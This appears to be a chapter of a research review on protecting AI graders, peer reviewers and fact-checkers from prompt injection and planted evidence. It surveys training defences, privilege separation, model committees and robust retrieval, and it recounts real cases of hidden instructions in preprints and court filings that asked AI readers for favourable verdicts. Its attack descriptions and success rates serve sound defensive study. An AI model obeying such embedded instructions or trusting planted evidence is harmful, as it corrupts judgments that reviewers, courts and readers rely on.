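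OpenAI deployed a related method, which it calls an instruction hierarchy, in its 2024 commercial model GPT-4o mini. The hierarchy has more levels than StruQ, with the developer's system message above the user's message and tool output below both.

*SecAlign*, from an overlapping team, starts from a gap in StruQ's training, which shows the model the right response but never the wrong one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, give the model both. They take an ordinary training example, insert a random instruction from another example into its data, and pair the response to the real instruction (y₁) with the response to the inserted one (y₂). The model then minimizes

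loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(y₁|x) / p₀(y₁|x)) − log(p(y₂|x) / p₀(y₂|x)) ] )

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ is the same function as in PIShield's probe. The loss falls as the right response becomes more likely than it was before training and the wrong one becomes less likely. The constant β controls how far the model may drift from its original behavior. The method determines which response is right, so no one has to label data by hand.

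On five models, handwritten attacks never succeeded against SecAlign. Search-based attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, under a quarter of their success rate against StruQ. Against the best earlier defenses, including those that change only the prompt, they had succeeded more than 40% of the time. Chen and colleagues also reported that the models stayed about as useful as before.

That last finding did not hold in a larger test by some of the same researchers. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which then completed 45.9% of a set of web-browsing tasks, compared with 62.2% for the undefended model. One reason was that SecAlign's training always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when it came from the user. When asked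 to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, a model trained this way returned an empty answer. Such a model might also ignore a reminder placed after an essay, in which case sandwiching and training would work against each other.

Moving about half of the training injections to the start of the data largely fixed this. The model then completed 84.5% of harmless tasks in AgentDojo, the agent test that Liu also used, up from 15.5% and above the undefended model's 59.8%. The researchers also took the example responses from the model itself, whereas SecAlign had used an older model's responses. The resulting model, Meta-SecAlign, completed 59.5% of the web tasks. It cut attack success from 14.7% to 1.9% in AgentDojo, and from 99.7% to 4.0% in SEP, a test of whether models separate instructions from data.

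Meta has released 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions under licenses that allow commercial use, and they need no extra computation once trained. The smaller one proved to be of limited use for agents in a November 2026 test. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that it completed 2 of 40 harmless AgentDojo tasks, the same number as the undefended Llama model it came from. No attack succeeded against either model, but this is little evidence that the defense works, because the undefended model can hardly use the tools. The smaller version may be more useful for grading essays, which requires no tools.

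### Training a reviewer against hidden prompts

For an AI reviewer, resistance has a simple definition. If R(p) is the score for paper p and t is text inserted to influence it, a resistant reviewer satisfies

R(p + t) ≈ R(p)

*SafeReview* (Xin, Weng et al., 2026) trains for this directly by setting two models against each other. The generator writes hidden prompts for papers and is rewarded for how much they raise the paper's score. The reviewer then learns from pairs of its own reviews, with the review of the clean paper as the right response and the review of the altered paper as the wrong one. This applies SecAlign's form of training to a judgment. The generator then trains against the improved reviewer, and the cycle repeats, so the reviewer keeps facing attacks aimed at its current weaknesses.

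The reviewer was DeepReviewer-14B, an open model built for assessing papers, and the main generator was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Xin and colleagues trained them on eight high-end graphics processors, using 500 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They then tested them on 1,286 papers from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and compared the reviewer's decisions with ICLR's.

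| Reviewer | Rejected papers that it would accept | Rank correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no attack | 30.1% | 0.365 |
| Original, under attack | 48.3% | 0.354 |
| With a warning in the prompt | 43.6% | 0.365 |
| With the detector PromptGuard 2 | 10.6% | 0.270 |
| After one round of training | 40.5% | 0.343 |
| SafeReview | 38.2% | 0.409 |

Under attack, the original reviewer accepted 18 percentage points more of the papers that the conference had rejected, and SafeReview reversed a little over half of that increase. Most of the improvement came from the first round of training. Later rounds lowered the rate by only another 2.3 points, though they helped more with the ranking of papers. The detector's rate of 10.6% was far lower than SafeReview's, but with PromptGuard 2 in place, the system also rejected 88.1% of the papers that the conference had accepted.

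SafeReview's resistance to hidden prompts did not make it worse at ordinary reviewing. On papers without hidden prompts, it wrongly rejected 36.7% of accepted papers, compared with 45.9% for the original reviewer. Its correlation with human scores was 0.391, slightly higher than the original's but still low. A conference would therefore have reason to hesitate to use it even if no authors hid prompts in their papers.

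The method also requires access to the model's weights, so it can't be used with rented models. Xin and colleagues trained and tested only against inserted text that contains instructions. The reviewer should always ignore such text completely, so the right answer was easy to define. It is harder to define when an author rewrites the abstract in more confident language, because there is no clean version to recover and some of the new wording may deserve credit.

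Other proposals for AI reviewers are closer to detection. In *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?*, Zhao, Khan and colleagues (2026) divided a paper into paragraphs and figures and compared each piece with a collection of known attacks. They reported no false positives, but their method, like PhantomLint, depends on a list of earlier attacks. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked the AI reviewer to look for injections. This made attacks much less successful, but an attacker who adapted to the defense could partly get around it.

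### Keeping the submission away from decisions

Training makes a bad response less likely but can't rule it out. Privilege separation, an idea from operating systems, aims for a guarantee. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't act, while a privileged model chooses the actions and never sees the text. In the strict version, the privileged model can pass the quarantined model's result to the user but can't read it. This is enough for an assistant that summarizes email, but it fails when the next action depends on what the text contains.

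*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the rule slightly. Its quarantined model may return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer fixed in advance. These can't hold a sentence, so they can't carry an instruction. A scheduling assistant, for example, can receive a time when the other person is free, such as Friday at three, without reading that person's email.

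The researchers built three agents with this design and compared them with ordinary versions:

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary → separated | Attack success, ordinary → separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Software bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, and the tests only confirmed them. The protection made the bug-fixing agent less effective because bug reports explain problems in prose, but the privileged model received only categories, file numbers and line numbers. Applying the design also takes work, because each new task needs its own set of permitted values. Jacob and colleagues needed considerable testing to find one that worked for bug fixing.

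This approach protects actions much better than judgments. An assistant that summarizes email doesn't need to send money, so its designer can withhold that power from the part that reads messages, and then no email can trigger a payment. A grader, however, has to read an essay whose author wants a high mark. The designer could quarantine the model that reads the essay and let it output only a whole number from 1 to 10. That number can't contain a command, but instructions hidden in the essay could still cause the model to output a 10.

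The shopping agent already contains a judge of this kind. Its quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. A dishonest review could still get a 10. The agent limits the damage by taking the median of all reviews, so if four honest reviews score 3, 4, 4 and 5, adding a 10 leaves the median at 4. An essay has only one author, so there are no honest scores to outweigh a dishonest one. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not stop deception, which they treat as a separate problem from prompt injection.

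Separation can still limit what a successful attack can do. If a recruiter's model reads one CV at a time and can only return a score, a hidden instruction in one CV can't lower a rival's score or leak another applicant's address. The recruiter can also replace the overall score with narrow questions, such as whether the CV shows five years of Java programming, and have ordinary code add up the answers. The applicant would then need several false answers, and a person could check each one against the CV in seconds.

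The bug-fixing agent takes this further by also limiting the options. A planner that never sees the text of the untrusted bug report writes three repair plans. A quarantined judge that has read the report picks one and returns only its number. An attacker who controlled the judge could make it choose the worst plan but could not add anything to that plan. This works because the system writes the options, whereas in grading and peer review they come from people with a stake in the result.

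### Committees of different models

Asking for several opinions is another way to weaken an attack on a judgment, but the opinions have to be different enough. DeepReviewer produces four ratings for each paper, all from the same model. Xin and colleagues looked at 140 papers on which their defense had worked and measured how much the four ratings varied. On the clean papers, the standard deviation averaged 0.88. Under attack, the original reviewer's fell to 0.09, and on most papers all four ratings were the same number, almost always a 6, which was just enough for acceptance. The four reviewers shared one model's weakness, so outvoting it was impossible. (Such sudden agreement could itself serve as a warning sign.)

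A committee of different models can do better if an attack that fools one member often fails on another. Suppose an attack fools each of n judges with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it fools a majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With seven judges and p = 30%, the attack wins the vote 13% of the time. With p = 60% it wins 71% of the time, so the committee does worse than a single member. This is the Condorcet jury theorem, first developed for human juries: voting helps when the members are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong.

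In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) tested committees of judge models against an automated attack that adapts its text to the judge. An attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or changed the outcome of a comparison. When models judged alone, 73.8% of attacks succeeded against Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B and 42.9% against Claude 3 Opus, the most resistant of the five judges. Against mixed committees of three, five and seven models, the success rates were 39.4%, 26.8% and 19.3%. With three filters used together, including a perplexity check, 42.1% of attacks still succeeded.

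Maloyan compares the committees with Gemma, which makes their gain as large as possible. A developer who could afford a committee could also afford the best single judge, Claude 3 Opus. Compared with Opus, a committee of three gained only 3.5 points, well within the margin of error of about 7. A committee of seven gained almost 24 points, which is a real improvement but takes about seven times as much computation. The extra waiting time is small if the models run in parallel.

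The jury theorem does not explain this result, since attacks succeeded more than half the time against three of the five judges that Maloyan tested individually. Maloyan suggests that an attack tuned to one model works less well on others. Attacks transferred from one open model to another at rates between 50.5% and 62.6%, and models from different developers probably have less similar weaknesses than models from the same family. If Maloyan's explanation is right, the protection depends on the attacker not tuning the text against the whole committee. The satellite company Viasat uses JudgeGuard, Maloyan's program for testing how well judges withstand attacks, but this is not an example of a deployed committee.

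Committees of models suit almost any task, because members can vote on a label or take the median of their scores. For essays and scientific papers, which have no answer key, a committee may be the only one of these cross-checks available. Committees protect less against text that every model rates highly for the same reason, such as confident wording they have all learned to associate with good work.

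### Answers that a program can check

Some tasks allow checks that no wording can influence. A grader of programming exercises can run each submission against a set of tests. Jacob and colleagues measured their bug-fixing agents this way, counting a repair only if it passed the tests for that bug. A comment praising the code does not help it pass. The tests should run in isolation because the author controls the program. They also cover only what the examiner thought to test, and a reader must still judge whether the code is clear enough for someone else to maintain.

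For questions with a short correct answer, such as a date or a quantity, the examiner can supply a reference answer and have ordinary code check the submitted answer against it. A translation or a summary has many good versions, so a language model has to make the comparison, which means a model reads the author's text again. The reference at least gives the model a fixed standard. A literature essay or a new scientific result has no reference answer, because originality is part of what the assessor should reward.

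Fact-checkers can check claims about numbers by calculating. In the library case, a model would find the old and new opening hours, and a program would work out the increase. The councillor's talk of long-neglected readers has no effect on the division. But the program uses whatever numbers the model gives it, so it doesn't protect against the friend's history page.

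## The case for checking claims against outside evidence

The friend's local history page, which falsely gives the library's old opening hours as 20 a week, would get past most of the defenses described so far because it contains no instructions. A committee would not help, since every member would read the same number. Schlichtkrull calls it an "attack by content" when someone misleads an AI system with false, slanted or incomplete information instead of commands.

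Reading the page more closely would not reveal the error. Schlichtkrull cites research in which even human experts did no better than chance at recognizing deception from the surface of a statement. Language models can also imitate the style of reliable writing, so a classifier trained on style has few cues for telling reliable text from unreliable text.

The system also cannot protect itself by refusing to be influenced by what it reads. An assistant that ignored everything it read about ticket prices could never find the cheapest flight, and a fact-checker that ignored its evidence would be back to answering from memory. Schlichtkrull concludes that AI systems should treat a doubtful text as careful readers do, by looking for other sources and finding out who wrote it.

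Schlichtkrull writes mainly about AI agents that shop or do research for a user, but the argument also applies to assessors. A fact-checker already looks for evidence on a claim, and would have to check the pages it finds as carefully as the claim itself. A grader could check the dates in a history essay, and a recruiter could ask a university to confirm a degree. No outside source can settle whether the essay is well argued, so this approach covers only the factual part of a grader's work.

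### Five steps

Schlichtkrull proposes a five-step procedure, adapted from automated fact-checking. The first step is to choose which claims to check, since searching for evidence on every sentence of every page would be slow and expensive. The system can accept or reject a claim after a cheaper check if little depends on it or if the answer is almost certain. On the history page, the figure of 20 hours is worth a search because the verdict depends on it, but the name of the library's architect is not worth one.

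The system then retrieves evidence on the chosen claims, from several sources if possible. In the third step, source criticism, it judges how far to trust each source. Some earlier programs rated the bias and accuracy of news outlets from the outlets' own writing, which brings back the problem of style. Schlichtkrull has worked on an alternative in which the system searches again, this time for information about the source. In the library case, this might reveal that the page went up last week and its owner is a friend of the councillor.

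In the fourth step, the system weighs the evidence and the reliability of the sources and decides what to believe. It needs a rule for when it finds no evidence or good sources disagree. In the last step, it explains the decision to the user, including why it trusted one source over another. People tend to rely too much on AI decisions, and Schlichtkrull cites a study in which explanations reduced this tendency as long as they were easy to understand. A resident of Eastmere who saw that the verdict rested on the friend's page might well object.

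### An experiment with ready-made warnings

Schlichtkrull tested 19 models on 60 invented cases, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products. Claude Opus 4 drafted the cases and Schlichtkrull edited them. Each case gave the model a user's task and a misleading document it had supposedly found, such as an advertisement for an investment service with returns of 8% to 12% a month. The model had to say whether it would pass the information on to the user.

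Schlichtkrull then repeated the test, adding to the prompt a sentence that refuted the document, a critical description of its source, or both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that the models passed on.

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
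| o4-mini | 85.0% | 58.3% | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 65.0% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 19 | 87.7% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

Without help, every model passed along more than 60% of the documents. The fact-check cut the average by more than half, and the source warning cut it further. Cohere's Command R+ did worst with both kinds of help, still passing along nearly a third. Larger models were not consistently better. The smallest Llama model did best of the four in its family, and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the larger Claude Opus 4.

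Fake charities were the hardest cases. Without help, 18 of the 19 models relayed all ten. Schlichtkrull had expected these cases to be difficult because people donate most just after a disaster, when there is little reliable information online about who is collecting the money.

The experiment shows that models use good warnings when given them. It does not test whether a system could produce such warnings, since Schlichtkrull wrote them and put them in the prompt. The warnings were also always correct, whereas the best automated fact-checkers at the time gave correct verdicts on only 60% to 65% of real-world claims, according to the same paper. Models may accept wrong fact-checks as readily as correct ones.

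All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. Llama 3.1 8B passed none of them on once it had a source warning, which could mean that it judged them well or that it rejects anything with a warning attached. A test with honest documents and unfair warnings would distinguish the two. The difference matters for an assessor because a rival could publish an unfair attack on an honest source. Passing a document on is also a less serious failure than believing it, since a research assistant might reasonably mention a doubtful advertisement and add a caution.

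General advice to be skeptical helped less than specific warnings. Schlichtkrull gave Grok 3 the official instructions for the version that answers questions on X, which include advice not to trust sources blindly. With these instructions, Grok 3 relayed 65% of the documents, compared with 91.7% under the ordinary prompt. Removing the cautionary lines raised the rate only to 70%, so most of the improvement came from something else in the instructions.

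### When the evidence is planted

A system that checks one page against others depends on the accuracy of those other pages. Schlichtkrull acknowledges that attackers can put false material into the sources a fact-checker relies on, and cites an early demonstration by Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022), in *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*. They used Grover, a language model trained on news, to write ten fake articles for each of a large set of claims, then added the articles to the Wikipedia text that three fact-checking programs searched.

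Accuracy fell from 73% to 29% for one program, from 71% to 29% for another, and from 76% to 52% for the most resistant. A single fake sentence among the evidence for each claim cut the first program's accuracy to 35%. Ordinary news articles on the same subjects lowered the first two programs' accuracy by only about three percentage points, so the large drops came from text written to support a particular claim. Du and colleagues also showed evidence to paid online workers, who identified less than a quarter of the machine-written sentences.

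True evidence gave some protection. On claims that Wikipedia text refuted, the most resistant program's accuracy fell only from 79% to 72%. On claims that Wikipedia had too little information to settle, accuracy fell from 73% to 32%, usually because the program now considered them supported. The library claim is closer to the second group, since few people write about a town library's opening hours.

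These programs are older than today's fact-checkers, and the test was harsh in that Grover wrote each article from the exact wording of the claim. In about a fifth of cases, it may have copied the claim into the article. Later work suggests that newer programs are also vulnerable. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that planted passages reversed the verdicts of LLM-based fact-checkers in 86% of attempts on average, and often worked even when the checker had also retrieved strong evidence for the right answer. Liu and colleagues report that planted evidence has also misled two advanced agentic fact-checkers, which plan their own searches. One is the six-step competition winner described earlier.

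Liu and colleagues found published defenses for only 13 of the 53 attacks in their survey. Of the 13 attacks that target evidence, just two had published defenses, one of which addresses evidence that omits important details. Attackers can also hide evidence. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) distinguishes planting false evidence from camouflaging true evidence so that the checker fails to find it. A checker that overlooks the library's old timetable has no evidence to contradict the friend's page.

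### Altered facts and embedded instructions

A model that resists embedded instructions may still treat planted facts as true. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 638 claims about politics, entertainment, science, medicine, history and everyday life. Each checker received three documents per claim, of which none, one, two or all three were planted. Some planted documents were real articles with decisive facts changed, such as a date or a dose. Others contained an instruction to the checker.

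The next table gives the accuracy of GPT-5.4 when it makes a single judgment and when it uses STEEL, a method in which the model assesses the evidence in several stages before it decides.

| Method and type of planted document | None planted | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judgment, altered facts | 50.2% | 38.7% | 33.2% | 18.2% |
| Single judgment, instructions | 50.2% | 40.9% | 7.5% | 1.9% |
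| STEEL, altered facts | 53.9% | 32.9% | 17.1% | 6.3% |
| STEEL, instructions | 53.9% | 52.5% | 53.3% | 42.8% |

Accuracy is low even without planted documents, because a verdict counted as correct only if it exactly matched the correct label out of six. Instructions in two of the three documents hardly affected STEEL, but altered facts in two documents cut its accuracy by more than two thirds. STEEL also did worse on altered facts than the single judgment. Wang and colleagues conclude that resistance to instructions does not imply resistance to false content, which supports Schlichtkrull's main point.

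Other results are less encouraging for Schlichtkrull's remedy. A third method, SAFE, splits a claim into separate facts and checks each one, but it gave no general protection because each check used the same planted documents. On clean evidence with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SAFE also used about four times as many tokens per correct verdict as the single judgment and was less accurate.

When one of three documents was altered, STEEL's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points, even though unaltered documents were still the majority. The model was therefore not simply following the majority, which some defenses try to make it do.

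### What an honest majority can guarantee

When a model reads ten passages together, one planted passage can affect how it interprets the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by having the model answer the question from each passage separately. Their program, RobustRAG, ignores replies that amount to "I don't know" and combines the rest, using a vote for multiple-choice questions. A fact-checker's verdict is like a multiple-choice answer, since the model chooses from a few fixed labels.

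A planted passage now controls only its own vote. The right answer is therefore certain to win if

a > b + m

where a is the number of honest passages that lead the model to the right answer, b is the number that lead it to the most popular wrong answer, and m is the number of planted passages. In the worst case, all m planted votes go to that wrong answer. Suppose a checker finds ten pages about the library's old hours, and one of them is the friend's. Of the nine honest pages, six lead to the answer 30, one gives 20 by mistake and two don't say. Six is greater than one plus one, so the checker will answer 30 whatever the friend writes, even if the page also contains an instruction.

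This guarantee is stronger than a good test result because it covers every text an attacker could plant, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Xiang and colleagues measured how often it applied on 100 multiple-choice questions, using the top ten results from Google Search. With one planted passage among the ten, the right answer was guaranteed for 71% of the questions with Mistral-7B and 69% with Llama-2-7B. With nothing planted, the two systems answered 81% and 78% correctly. RobustRAG was moderately slower, taking between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as an ordinary system.

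Questions with short free-text answers are harder because a program has to recognize when differently worded replies agree. The guarantee covered 26% to 38% of these questions. It disappeared when five of the ten passages were planted, because five votes from genuine passages can't outnumber five from planted ones.

The guarantee depends on how many planted passages reach the model, and RobustRAG does nothing to limit that number. Xiang and colleagues expect a good search engine to keep it small, and leave protecting the search itself to future work. That is reasonable for a question about the world's highest mountain, which thousands of sites can answer. But there may be only three or four honest pages about the library, and the friend could put up five false ones. RobustRAG would count these as five votes, although one person wrote them all. Honest websites can add to the problem by copying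 a false statement from one another, and Schlichtkrull notes that misleading documents from different sources often cluster together.

Separate readings also make it harder to combine information. To check whether the library doubled its hours, a system needs both the old timetable and the new one. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into parts. The checker could hold one vote on the old hours and another on the new, then divide the new figure by the old. Finally, calculating a guarantee requires knowing the right answer, so the calculation can measure how robust a system is on test questions but can't certify a verdict on a new claim.

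### Using contradictions and search rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but then checks the answers for contradictions. A second model estimates the probability that each pair of answers conflicts, and the program links two documents if this probability is above 0.5. It then finds the largest group of documents with no links between them and gives only that group to the main model. If two groups are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked search results.

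Twenty documents can form about a million possible groups, which a computer can check quickly. The number doubles with each additional document, so for longer lists Shen and colleagues use smaller samples, chosen so that more reliable documents appear more often.

They prove that the chosen group is very likely to contain no planted documents, as long as no more than a fifth of the documents are planted, the list is long enough and the second model makes few mistakes. If the second model made no mistakes, the method would work whenever fewer than half the documents were planted. The model they used is right about 91% of the time on an ordinary test of contradictions and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, and an attacker would presumably aim for the difficult kind. The method also relies on planted documents leading to answers that conflict with the honest ones, but a slanted page may not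 contradict anything. If the friend wrote a glowing history of the library that left out the old hours, the method would have no basis for excluding it.

Xiang and colleagues do not rely on search rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues reply that search engine developers have spent more than two decades countering such manipulation, so attackers struggle to get a high rank. But that experience comes mostly from ordinary web search. Wang and colleagues describe a newer practice, generative engine optimization, in which publishers adapt their pages so that AI search tools will find and cite them. Shen and colleagues' basic method uses rank only to break ties, which is a cautious compromise because a highly ranked false page can win only if it belongs to a group at least as large as the honest one.

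*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how each retrieved document shifts a model's internal representation of the question, and discards documents whose effect differs from that of the majority. Its proof also assumes that most of the documents are honest.

### Filters for retrieved passages

Other defenses try to recognize planted passages but offer no formal guarantee. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, tested several of these filters on fluent false sentences written by a language model. Because each sentence was about a specific claim, they made up as much as 35% of the search results, despite being only 3.1% to 7.4% of the evidence collections.

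An earlier filter, RAGDefender, had a reported detection rate of 94%, but it caught only 27% to 38% of these sentences. Its developers had tested it on passages produced by an automated search, which tend to read unnaturally, while the new sentences used the vocabulary and style of real evidence. RAGDefender worked best on unnatural text, as do the perplexity filters that screen text for LLM judges.

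Qazi and colleagues then built a filter called GLAD. It scores 20 retrieved sentences for suspicion, based on how much each differs from the others in meaning and vocabulary, and passes the ten least suspicious to the fact-checker. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences. Discarding ten sentences at random would have removed about 50%, so the improvement is useful but smaller than it first appears. On the harder of two sets of claims, GLAD restored 73% to 80% of the lost performance. It had almost no effect when nothing was planted, so an operator could leave it on permanently.

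Qazi and colleagues planted false sentences only in the evidence used to train the fact-checker, and the evidence for the test claims was clean. GLAD therefore helped to produce a better-trained checker, but the test did not show whether GLAD works against a false page that appears on the day of the search. The false sentences were also written without knowledge of the GLAD filter, and the researchers consider the most urgent next step to be a test against an attacker who knows about it.

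Filters can also remove too much. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested TrustRAG, a filter that looks for clusters of suspicious documents, on questions about fictional events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Such a filter can look safe in tests on well-known facts, because the model can answer from memory, but it would seriously reduce accuracy on recent claims.

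All these methods treat disagreement with the other documents as a warning sign. This is sensible when most documents are right, but sometimes a single official record is right and a dozen articles repeat the same mistake. A filter that judges documents only by similarity might discard the library's own timetable. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026) notes that such defenses still depend on the quality of the search and the reliability of the sources.

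### Source ratings

Source ratings provide information that similarity can't. A checker that can identify the library's own site can give the timetable there more weight than a dozen copied articles. NewsGuard's chatbot goes further and searches only vetted outlets, which would exclude the friend's page. A rating also applies to everything a source publishes, so it can be ready before a claim appears. This may be why ratings look promising in practice, even without counting the strong effect that source warnings had in Schlichtkrull's experiment.

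The drawback is that ratings don't cover every source. Eastmere's local newspaper, one of the few places to report on the library, may be unrated. If the checker ignores unrated sites, it loses the newspaper, but if it treats them as average, it gives the friend's page the same weight as the newspaper. Running a second search for information about each source could help, although an attacker can also plant flattering descriptions of a source.

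Good ratings can also be out of date or too broad. Du and colleagues point out that nationalist bias affected the Croatian Wikipedia for at least ten years, and that employees of a medical device company edited Wikipedia articles to make treatments with its product look better. Schlichtkrull adds that some financial fraudsters build a good reputation and later exploit it. Ratings can be unfair to honest sources, too. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists rated claims from men as more credible than claims from women, and warns that automated systems may learn the same bias.

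### Archives of earlier fact-checks

Misleading claims often reappear, sometimes years after a journalist has refuted them. Schlichtkrull therefore recommends that AI systems consult collections of published fact-checks, such as Google's Fact Check Explorer. Professional fact-checkers write the entries, so outsiders can't add to these collections as easily as to the open web. When a claim matches an existing fact-check, the system can also skip most of the work of finding and weighing evidence.

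Researchers usually keep such articles out of their tests, since a system that finds the published verdict has only shown that it can look up an answer. Excluding them makes sense in research, but in practice a correct answer is valuable however the system finds it. The main limitation is that a new claim has no earlier fact-check. An archive could help with a years-old rumor about vaccines, but it would contain nothing about the Eastmere library. The system must also check that an old article concerns the same claim, because a verdict on last year's opening hours may be wrong this year.

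### Abstaining when evidence conflicts

Sometimes the best response to conflicting evidence is no verdict. AVeriTeC's fourth label allows for this, and Wang and colleagues include the label "uncertain" for claims with too little evidence or strong conflicts. With separate votes, a simple rule would be to give a verdict only if

w − r > t

where w is the number of votes for the leading answer, r is the number for the runner-up and t is the number of planted pages that the operator wants to allow for. Suppose t is 2. If six pages say 30 hours and one says 20, the lead is five and the checker can answer. Even if two of the six were planted, 30 would still lead by four to one. If five pages say 30 and three say 20, the lead is only two, and the checker should abstain. The result could be a tie without the planted pages.

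A higher t gives more protection but fewer verdicts. It is better suited to a newsroom that can investigate undecided claims than to a social network with millions of posts a day. For the library, where the checker may find only four pages, a t of 2 would require at least three votes to none.

Abstaining also makes attacks easier. Someone who wants to stop a checker from confirming an accurate report only needs to plant enough pages to narrow the accurate version's lead, rather than make the false version win. The councillor might also be content with "undecided", which is a much better label than "refuted" in an election year. An operator can reduce the incentive by showing readers the conflicting sources along with the label. Eastmere's voters would then see both the library's own timetables and a week-old history page.

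## The case for leaving the verdict to people, and the incidents behind it

When a checker abstains, someone still has to decide. For the library claim, that might be a journalist at Eastmere's local newspaper. Supporters of human verdicts want a person to make the decision and answer for it wherever the stakes are high, even when the automated system reports high confidence. The system may still find evidence, point out errors or suggest a mark. Supporters also want institutions to punish attempts to manipulate an assessor as misconduct, even when the attempts fail.

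A human reader has no reason to obey an instruction written for a machine. A person can also explain a verdict and face consequences for a careless one. *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that peer review breaks down when nobody can trace a judgment to the person who made it.

A human verdict gives less protection against planted evidence. A journalist who found the friend's history page would read the same false figure as the machine, and the online workers whom Du and colleagues tested failed to detect most machine-written evidence. The case for human verdicts is strongest for embedded instructions, which have now appeared in real papers and lawsuits.

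### Eighteen preprints

In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post work before peer review. It counted 17 such papers from 14 institutions, according to *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026). For *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers. Ten asked for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept, and two for both. The other three had much longer instructions, which listed the strengths a review should praise and the trivial weaknesses it could mention.

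Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others defended it as a trap for lazy reviewers who hand their work to an AI model. Lin rejects this defense because a genuine trap would reveal the use of AI without helping the author, for example by asking for a review of a different paper, whereas all 18 instructions favored the author. But Lin does not accuse every author of deliberate deception, since the wording was often nearly identical and some may have copied it without much thought. Lin classifies the practice as a "questionable research practice", which is less serious than fabrication or plagiarism.

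Nobody has shown that any of the 18 instructions changed a verdict. An instruction can work only if a reviewer gives the paper to an AI model, and the preprints don't show whether anyone did, or how common such instructions are. Lin ran the same searches on four other preprint sites and found none, and neither did a search for published papers. But authors can add an instruction for the review and delete it before publication, so Lin treats 18 as a minimum. For example, Nick Brown found a tiny text box in one preprint, and Retraction Watch reports that the journal's version of that paper does not contain it.

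### Court filings in Brazil and Connecticut

The first court cases came from Brazil, where labor courts use an AI tool called Galileu. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1497* describes a petition in the state of Pará in which Galileu reportedly detected hidden instructions. The OECD's *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (2026) records the court's fine against two lawyers in May 2026. The fine was 10% of the claim's value, about R$84,250, and the court also notified the state bar association, according to OAB/MT, the bar association of another Brazilian state. The OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) reports a similar case in Bahia, where a labor court sanctioned another lawyer after Galileu detected the attempt.

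In a Connecticut court case, a person found an instruction to AI models hidden in a filing. A plaintiff without a lawyer was suing New York Bariatric Group, and the chief clerk had denied a request for a default against the company. On July 24, 2026, the plaintiff filed a motion with hidden text telling any AI model that read it to agree with the filing and help reverse the clerk's decision. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) reports that someone at the court noticed the document had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) credits the discovery to the judge, Walter Spader, who was reading the filings on paper.

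The plaintiff kept hiding messages in filings after the court's warning. Masnick and Moody, in *prompt injection*, a collection of articles on the news site Techdirt, list three such filings, two of them from the morning of the hearing. The plaintiff called the original instruction an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages a joke. In an email to Koebler, the plaintiff argued that the instruction would either go unnoticed or reveal that the court was using AI. Lin's test for traps also applies here. The plaintiff could have audited the court by telling the model to include a harmless word, but instead told it to take the plaintiff's side.

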